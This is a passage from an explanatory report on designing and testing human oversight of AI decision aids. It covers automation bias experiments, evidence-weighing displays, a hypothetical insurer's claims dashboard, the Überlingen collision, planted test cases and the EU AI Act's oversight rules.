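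The right answer is less obvious in a recording of heart sounds than in a picture of a meal, where a person who thinks about it can see the rice that the AI missed. In the experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, where the AI became steadily less accurate, half of the 48 doctors and medical students had to classify each heart recording before they saw the AI's answer. The researchers expected this to help participants override wrong advice.

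In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the group that judged first averaged 52% correct and the group that saw the AI first averaged 65%. The researchers had also paired each sound in that block with a visual trace from a different recording, as another sign of trouble. When asked directly afterwards whether the system had changed, only a third of the judge-first group said it had become less reliable, compared with 42% of the other group.

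The trial is strong evidence against assuming that an initial judgement will protect people from bad advice, but it does not prove that judging first does harm. The groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment, although their patterns across the blocks did. Scores in the last block also varied widely within each group. A simple comparison of that block alone gives a plausible range from a 27-point disadvantage for judging first to an advantage of about two points.

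Inability to judge the sounds doesn't explain the failure well. The accuracy of the initial answers held steady, and in the last three blocks it was higher than accuracy after advice. What participants couldn't see was which side had made the mistake. Suppose a doctor is right in 75% of cases and believes that the AI is right in 96%, with independent errors. If they disagree about whether a sound is normal, one of them must be right. The probability that it is the AI is

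(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) ≈ 0.89.

A doctor who believes the 96% figure therefore has good reason to defer to the AI. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, the probability that it is right when they disagree is only 25%, but the doctor can't tell this from a single disagreement. The doctors learned the 96% figure at the start and did not see the correct diagnosis in any trial. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Repeatedly having to commit to an answer and then seeing the AI give a different one could have added to that doubt.

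Judging first does create a useful record of disagreements. In the example, the doctor and a 96% accurate AI should disagree in about 27% of cases. If the AI were always wrong, they would disagree whenever the doctor was right, which is 75% of cases. If the AI were working properly, fewer than one in 100 sets of ten cases would contain seven or more disagreements. A program could count disagreements and alert someone, who would have to find out whether the AI or the doctor had got worse. Schlicker and colleagues similarly propose that hospitals and developers monitor many cases for malfunctions, because they can detect them more easily than one doctor with one patient.

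Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making an initial judgement could also help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though each case would take longer. But judging first can make people too reluctant to accept good advice. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which radiologists who judged first made less use of AI advice, although the AI was more accurate.

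### Evidence for and against each answer

All of these remedies eventually show people the machine's answer. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes an alternative called evaluative AI, or hypothesis-driven decision support. The software may rule out unlikely answers or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any. The person chooses a hypothesis to examine, and the software shows the evidence for and against it.

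Le and colleagues built such a display using the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis *h*:

weight of evidence for *h* = ln[P(fact if *h* is true) / P(fact if *h* is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. The invented figures below illustrate this for the plumbing claim, where the two hypotheses are a burst pipe and a slow leak.

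| Fact | Share of burst-pipe claims | Share of slow-leak claims | Weight for a burst pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice says the joint failed suddenly | 40% | 10% | +1.39 |
| Photograph shows months of rot | 5% | 60% | −2.48 |

If the two causes were equally likely at the start and the facts are independent, the weights add up to about −1.10. That corresponds to odds of one to three, or a 25% probability, of a burst pipe. An overseer who saw both rows would probably uphold the refusal.

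But the insurer's detector can't process photographs, so its display would contain only the first row, and the probability of a burst pipe would appear to be 80%. Showing evidence for both hypotheses doesn't help if the software lacks the decisive fact. The pieces of evidence also need to be independent. If the plumber also wrote a letter saying that the joint failed suddenly, adding its weight to the invoice's would count one person's opinion twice.

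The weights can also mislead when the software gives an irrelevant fact a large weight. Le and colleagues give the example of dense hair in an image of a skin lesion, which a doctor should ignore whatever its weight. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the same approach to skin cancer images, showing evidence for and against several diagnoses.

In two experiments, Le and colleagues asked members of the public to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Participants divided 100 points among the three answers, so a confident mistake counted as worse than a hesitant one. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third, the hypothesis-driven group, saw the evidence for and against each price but no prediction.

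The hypothesis-driven group made the most accurate decisions. They followed wrong predictions less often than the group that saw a recommendation, but rejected correct ones slightly more often. The group that saw evidence for only one price did not see the prediction either, so its lower accuracy suggests that evidence about the alternatives helped, beyond any benefit from hiding the prediction. A fourth group with both a recommendation and evidence for every price would have shown whether designers need to remove the recommendation.

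That question is open because the 2025 vehicle experiment had the opposite result, with students more accurate when they had a recommendation. The house-price task may have suited the hypothesis-driven display better, or the results may differ because the two studies measured good decisions differently. Overseers can also easily work out the hidden recommendation if the software displays the total weight for each answer. An overseer in a hurry could pick the highest total without reading the evidence.

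Le and colleagues found that participants using the hypothesis-driven display relied more on the evidence shown and less on their own background knowledge. This is good when the display is complete, but an experienced claims overseer who knows that rot takes months to develop would do better to think about what the display leaves out.

In Benk and Miller's experiment, decisions took about 20 seconds longer, or two-thirds more time, when people read evidence for several answers than when they saw only a recommendation. An extra 20 seconds on each of the insurer's 585 flagged claims would add about three hours a week. If review time instead rose by two-thirds, 49 hours would become about 82. The insurer could limit the extra time by showing this evidence only for claims with several plausible causes.

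### Comparing the remedies

The evidence for these remedies varies in strength, and some of it concerns people who reject good advice rather than accept bad advice.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed explanation of a recommendation | Rejecting correct advice | Fairly strong, but mostly from students doing one kind of task; little sign that it helps people reject wrong advice | People agree more readily |
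| Confidence figures | Checking all advice equally | Mixed; no overall benefit in the 2024 experiment, some benefit where low-confidence advice was usually wrong | Less checking of confident errors |
| Warning that the system makes errors | Incomplete checking | One small dashboard experiment found more checking but no better choices | People may overrate their own decisions |
| Separate ratings instead of one score | Accepting a summary without looking behind it | No detectable benefit in the same experiment | More to read |
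| Judging first, waiting, or requesting advice | Following advice without thinking | Fewer errors from wrong advice in one online experiment, no overall gain; judging first did not help the doctors | Time, dislike of the system, less use of good advice |
| Evidence for and against each answer, without a recommendation | Fixing on one answer too early | Promising results from two experiments with members of the public | Time, and false assurance when decisive evidence is missing |

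## Choosing and testing the displays of an oversight dashboard

### When a recommendation is worth showing

Every remedy costs something, so the insurer still has to decide how directive its screen should be. The formula used earlier for the icing experiment counted all errors equally. Suppose instead that an error made when the system is wrong costs *k* times as much as one made when it is right. With reliability *p*, a gain in accuracy *G* when the system is right and a loss *L* when it is wrong, a recommendation is better than a status display when

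*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *k* × *L*, or equivalently *p* > *kL* / (*G* + *kL*).

In an invented example, overseers with a status display decide 93% of cases correctly when the system is right and 65% when it is wrong. With a recommendation, they decide 97% and 50% correctly, a gain of 4 points when the system is right (*G*) and a loss of 15 when it is wrong (*L*). If all errors are equally serious, the recommendation is better when the system is right in more than about 79% of cases. If errors made when the system is wrong are ten times as serious, the system has to be right in more than about 97% of cases.

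Between those two figures, the better choice depends on how serious each kind of error is. At 90% reliability, 1,000 cases would produce 98 errors with the status display and 77 with the recommendation. But 35 of the status display's errors and 50 of the recommendation's would happen when the system is wrong. If each of those errors counts as ten of the others, the weighted total is 413 for the status display and 527 for the recommendation.

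The time available, the ease of checking and the chance of undoing a mistake all shift the break-even point.

| Situation (invented figures) | *G* | *L* | Break-even, equal costs | Break-even, tenfold cost when the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 4 | 15 | 79% | 97% |
| Evidence is easy to check | 4 | 5 | 56% | 93% |
| Overseers can undo four in five of the errors made when the system is wrong | 4 | 15 | 43% | 88% |
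| Only seconds to act | 25 | 10 | 29% | 80% |

Easy checking helps because overseers catch more of the wrong recommendations, 60% instead of 50% in the example. Undoing errors reduces the harm they do, which has the same effect as a smaller *k*. The example assumes that people with a status display do much worse when they have only seconds to act, even if the system is right, because they have no time to turn a diagnosis into an action.

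A recommendation also saves working time, but that rarely makes up for the lost accuracy. In the original example, a system that is 75% reliable leads to 7.5 more errors per 1,000 cases with a recommendation than with a status display. If an error costs $1,000, that is $7.50 per case. At $30 an hour, the recommendation would have to save 15 minutes per case to break even, which is three times the length of the insurer's whole review.

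Average reliability can hide cases in which a recommendation does harm. Suppose 30% of claims have photographs, and a system is right about 71% of the time on those and 98% of the time on the rest. It is right about 90% of the time overall, which is above the 79% mark, but it falls below that mark on claims with photographs. With equal costs, the insurer should recommend actions on claims without photographs and show only a diagnosis on claims with them.

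"Reverse and pay" is the right action for only 15% of the claims that the insurer's present detector flags, which is far below every break-even point in the table. Advising "Uphold" on every flagged claim would be right for the other 85%, but it would not help overseers find the 90 wrong decisions. The formula is meant for advice that varies with the case, and the accuracy figures have to come from tests of the insurer's own overseers.

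### Collision avoidance and the Überlingen accident

The strongest case for direct commands comes from TCAS, a system that warns airline crews of other aircraft on a collision course. Its traffic advisories work as a status display, drawing attention to a nearby aircraft. Its resolution advisories are commands, such as "climb" or "descend".

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at the same height towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. The timings below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation agency.

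| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev crew starts to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
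| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the command to climb, and the pilot in command had answered that the controller was guiding them down.

A status display would have been a poor substitute for commands here. The Tupolev crew had been discussing the Boeing's symbol on their display for well over a minute before the first alert, trying to work out its position and altitude. It was dark, and the controller wrongly told them the other aircraft was to their right. Even if both crews had understood the danger perfectly, they would have had to choose opposite manoeuvres without talking to each other. If each had chosen at random between climbing and descending, they would have gone the same way half the time. TCAS gave them opposite commands, and a simulation by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation,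 showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed them.

The accident also shows that a command can make matters worse. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, late as it was, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would then have stayed level. Either the controller's commands or those from TCAS would have worked alone. The crews needed to know in advance which to obey, but the investigators found the international and national rules on this incomplete and partly contradictory. FlightGlobal reported that not all countries had given their pilots the same advice.

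The current rule removes most of the doubt. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's version, *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller, whose instructions could conflict with it, must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

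People do not always follow a rule, even when it is clear. Learmount describes a later near miss in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 ignored a command to descend and climbed as the controller had instructed, while the other crew correctly climbed. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. Some pilots also misread the command "adjust vertical speed", which always means to climb or descend more slowly, and did the opposite. "Adjust" is a poor word for this command because it does not specify whether to increase or reduce the speed.

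Pilots have also made the reverse mistake, treating a status alert as a command. Eurocontrol's *ACAS Bulletin 22* describes incidents in which pilots changed course or height against a controller's instructions after seeing only a traffic advisory or a symbol on the display. Designers who remove a command from a display therefore can't assume that people will stop treating the remaining information as a command.

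The software needed improvement too. Engineers had already developed a modification that would have made TCAS reverse its commands when the Tupolev kept descending. According to BFU, this would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing crew had followed the new command. A system that issues commands to several people should be able to change those commands when one person doesn't follow theirs.

### Why little time is not enough

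Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, was more cautious about time-critical work. She argued that a high level of automation suits rigid tasks in which the system rarely fails, but not military command, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* summarises the psychological part of the argument, that time pressure can make automation bias worse.

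Time pressure therefore increases *G*, because people have less time to work out an action themselves, but it can also increase *L*, because they have less time to notice that a recommendation is wrong. The friendly-fire incidents with the Patriot air defence system, described earlier, are examples of the second effect.

TCAS and Patriot both give people little time to act. TCAS keeps two aircraft apart using measurements of where they are, and an unnecessary climb usually does little harm. But an air defence crew has to judge who is in an aircraft and what they intend, which a radar track may not reveal, and nobody can undo a launch that has hit its target. An insurance claim also depends on context that the software may lack, but the overseer has minutes instead of seconds to review it, and this combination favours a status display.

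A display can also take a middle course and show which actions are safe without suggesting a particular one. In *Augmented Visual Feedback* (2020), Eisma, Borst and colleagues tested such a display with 24 engineering students, who had ten seconds to judge whether two aircraft on a radar picture would collide. For one group, a red zone marked the combinations of speed and direction that would lead to a conflict. If the tip of an aircraft's speed line lay inside the zone, the aircraft were on a collision course.

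Students with the red zone detected 93.4% of conflicts, compared with 79.1% for the others, and took about two seconds less. But they spent 57% of their time looking at the aircraft with the zone, compared with 29% in the other group, and about half as much time on the second aircraft. Their false alarm rate was not significantly lower, although the display was always right. False alarms were most common where the speed line crossed the red zone but ended safely beyond it, which suggests some students reacted to red and forgot the rule about the tip. Because the display never failed, the experiment doesn't show whether the students would have noticed an error in it.

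### Rebuilding the insurer's dashboard

The table gives a replacement for each part of the insurer's screen. Some of the choices are based on experiments, though none of these tested a claims dashboard. Several other choices are based only on inference.

| Part | New design | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Photographs, invoice and policy clause open side by side | Finding: people completed fewer checks when checks took more work. Inference: this layout will help them notice the rot |
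| Diagnosis | "Invoice describes a sudden failure; refusal cites a slow leak. Photographs not examined. About 15% of flags are right." | Finding: students judged advice better when they could see what the computer had left out. Inference: this wording will have a similar effect |
| Recommendation | None on flagged claims until reliability improves | Finding: wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong diagnoses in several experiments. The break-even points are calculated from invented figures |
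| Controls | "Uphold", "Reverse", "Pay part" and "Send an assessor", all the same size and colour, with none selected in advance | Inference, with some support from the faster and shorter checks of people whose aid offered to do the repair |
| Unflagged claims | A weekly sample of 100, half of it random and half from claims with photographs | Finding: people with other work seldom checked cases without a warning. Inference: a fixed sample will correct this |
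| Overseer's record | The decision, the reason, what the photograph showed, and the result of any appeal | Finding: more than half of those who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary evidence. Inference: writing down what they saw will help |

Putting the photograph on the screen won't help an overseer who looks at it without noticing the rot, so the new record includes a short question about what the photograph shows, with "can't tell" as one of the answers. Asking a question before the decision might catch that failure in time, but at 15 seconds a claim, it would take about two and a half hours a week across 585 claims. The insurer should first test whether it improves decisions.

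The system can hold approved payments until the end of the day, so that an overseer who notices a mistake in the afternoon can still cancel a payment approved that morning. The delay does most claimants little harm. Holding payments is easier than trying to prevent every wrong click, but it doesn't help if the overseer never notices the mistake.

Half of the sample is drawn from claims with photographs, which the detector can't process, and half is drawn at random to find weaknesses that nobody has thought of. Suppose that 1,500 of the 9,415 unflagged claims have photographs and that these contain eight of the ten errors the detector missed. Reviewing 50 of them a week would uncover an error about once every four weeks, compared with about once every 19 weeks for 50 claims drawn at random from all the unflagged ones. But the insurer can target photographs only because it already knows about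 that weakness. Reviewing both halves would take about eight hours a week.

Overseers would probably prefer to choose their own cases. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's weaknesses, checking borderline grades, or concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two are sensible ways to find errors, but the third could leave dull cases unreviewed. The insurer could let overseers filter the queue for part of the week but keep the fixed sample out of their control.

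The dashboard will also work badly if the organisation rewards speed. EDPS cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax records with welfare claims and sent people notices of supposed debts. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but management targets favoured issuing more of them, and many employees processed them without proper review. An insurer that pays staff bonuses for closing cases would probably have the same problem, even with the best dashboard in the table.

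### What a better screen did not give eight tutors

The study of tutors reviewing an AI learning assistant for a statistics course, described at the start, provides some evidence of what a redesign can achieve over months of ordinary work. After about two months, Faas and colleagues added several features to the tutors' interface: a filter for choosing conversations, a way to save conversations for later, comments on the tutors' feedback, a page for sharing cases with other tutors, and messages to students. They also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions once, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less.

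The tutors most valued the filter, which made a repetitive job less tedious, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. In questionnaires, all but one reported a greater sense of mastery than before the changes. But the changes did not remove their doubts about the effect of their comments, though one tutor noticed that the assistant had changed. Even a better screen could not have reported more updates unless more had been made.

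The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One tutor realised that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another. Others asked for guidance so that everyone would judge alike. An interface can display a standard and show people where they disagree, but somebody with authority over the assistant has to decide how it should behave. Faas and colleagues argue that otherwise the choice falls to whichever overseer happens to open the conversation.

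This study had eight participants, who used the new interface for about three weeks. It measured how they experienced the work but did not count the bad answers they caught, so it is unclear whether more satisfied tutors were better overseers. The tutors also liked learning from the assistant's answers, which could make them less independent judges of it.

The insurer needs a standard before it does any more work on the screen. Managers have to decide, for example, how much rot makes a leak "slow".

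### Planting cases with known answers

Once the insurer has a standard, it can test its overseers by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. A useful test needs at least three kinds of these cases.

| Planted case | Example | Correct response | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | The screen reads "Invoice confirms a slow leak", but the invoice describes a burst pipe | Reverse the refusal | How often overseers follow the advice |
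| Missing warning | A wrongful refusal, with no flag, in the weekly sample | Reverse the refusal | How often overseers miss it |
| Harmless but alarming | A correct refusal of a $90,000 claim, with a flag and an angry letter from a lawyer | Uphold the refusal | How often overseers reverse it |

The wrong advice should sometimes favour reversing a decision and sometimes upholding it, because a display can push people either way. The insurer can use the harmless cases to measure the false alarm rate, which Anthropic did not report for its 1,053 testers, and then calculate sensitivity and the evidence threshold for each screen. It should also record how long each decision takes and what the overseer reported seeing, and it must ensure that no planted claim leads to a real payment or letter.

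A perfect score on a short test proves little. If overseers miss a share *m* of such cases, the chance that they miss none of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this chance to 5%. For all but very small tests, the answer is close to

*m* = 3 / *n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 30 planted cases without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 10%, and it takes 300 to bring the bound down to 1%. With one miss the bound is about 4.7/*n*, and with two it is about 6.3/*n*. An insurer that planted 12 cases of one kind a week would need 25 weeks to reach 300.

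Comparing two displays takes many cases as well. Suppose the insurer expects overseers to handle 50% of wrong advice correctly with a recommendation and 65% with a diagnosis. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 170 planted cases per display. This assumes the cases are independent, but one careless overseer may miss many. If ten overseers per display judged 17 cases each, and the correlation between one person's results were 0.1, the insurer would need 2.6 times as many cases. It could recruit 26 overseers per display instead of ten, which would help much more than giving the same ten people more cases.

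Overseers who know about the tests may behave differently, which can make their scores too high or too low. Someone who expects a planted case this week may read every file more carefully, so the score will overstate how well they normally work. If the planted files share some oddity, such as the same invoice template, overseers may learn to catch the tests while missing real errors. But someone who suspects that an outrageous claim is only a test may approve it because no real family would be harmed, and the score will be too low. Suspicion can also lead people to reverse more decisions of every kind, which is another reason to include harmless cases.

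Planting errors also makes them more common. Only about one in 940 unflagged claims is wrong, so a sample of 100 usually contains no errors. If the insurer adds 12, overseers will soon expect to find some. People who expect errors probably look harder, so they will score better than they would on an ordinary sample. The insurer can reduce this problem by planting fewer cases over a longer period, but it will then wait longer for an answer.

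Keeping the tests completely secret would be hard, and staff who discovered them might reasonably feel deceived. It is better to tell overseers that tests happen but not when, and to build the planted files from real past errors with the names and amounts changed. The insurer can then compare the results with errors that come to light through appeals. If overseers catch 90% of planted errors but caught only 60% of similar real ones, the planted errors are too easy to spot or the files are too easy to recognise as tests. Appeals are an imperfect check, because people rarely appeal against a payment they should not have received.

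Airports already use planted cases for training as well as measurement. Threat image projection software inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they noticed. EDPS recommends the method to keep people attentive when real problems are rare, but gives no figures for how well it works. The space-capsule experiment offers some support, because an early failure had a protective effect there. To get this benefit, an insurer would need to tell overseers promptly when they miss a planted file. It should use the scores to judge the screen before using them to judge the staff, who would otherwise have a strong incentive to learn what planted files look like.

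### What European law and guidance require

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the system must enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. This requirement applies in particular to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, so choosing a status display does not avoid it.

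The awareness requirement is modest, since warnings and training had only limited effects in the experiments described earlier. A provider could make every overseer aware of automation bias and still give them a screen that leads them into it. The general requirement that oversight be effective is stronger, but the article sets no error rate or method of measurement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised automation bias.

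When a high-risk system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the law forbids anyone from acting on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates.

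| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates | 2 August 2028 |

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out which systems belong to each group. The listed insurance uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so a system that decides home insurance claims may well fall outside them. The hypothetical insurer would still have good reasons to check whether its overseers catch mistakes.

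The European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) guidance from September 2025 is more practical, although it offers no legal interpretation. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to oversee the system as if it made decisions automatically. It warns that even the colours on a screen can lead an overseer to accept a decision hastily. It also recommends giving people enough time, auditing how much they depend on the system, and examining whether they should record their own judgement before seeing its output. Where nobody can review every decision, it suggests reviewing a representative sample, with more checks on risky or uncertain cases.

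Some of this advice is better supported than the rest. The guidance recommends confidence scores and explanations, but it also cites an experiment in which wrong recommendations with simple explanations made 220 clinicians less accurate at choosing antidepressants. Judging first did not protect the doctors in the heart-sound experiment. The guidance also describes having two people assess a case without knowing each other's decision, but Skitka's experiment with two-person crews did not test this arrangement. It would double the insurer's review time on each claim assessed this way, so the insurer might reserve the second overseer for large payments and for refusals that could leave a family without a home.
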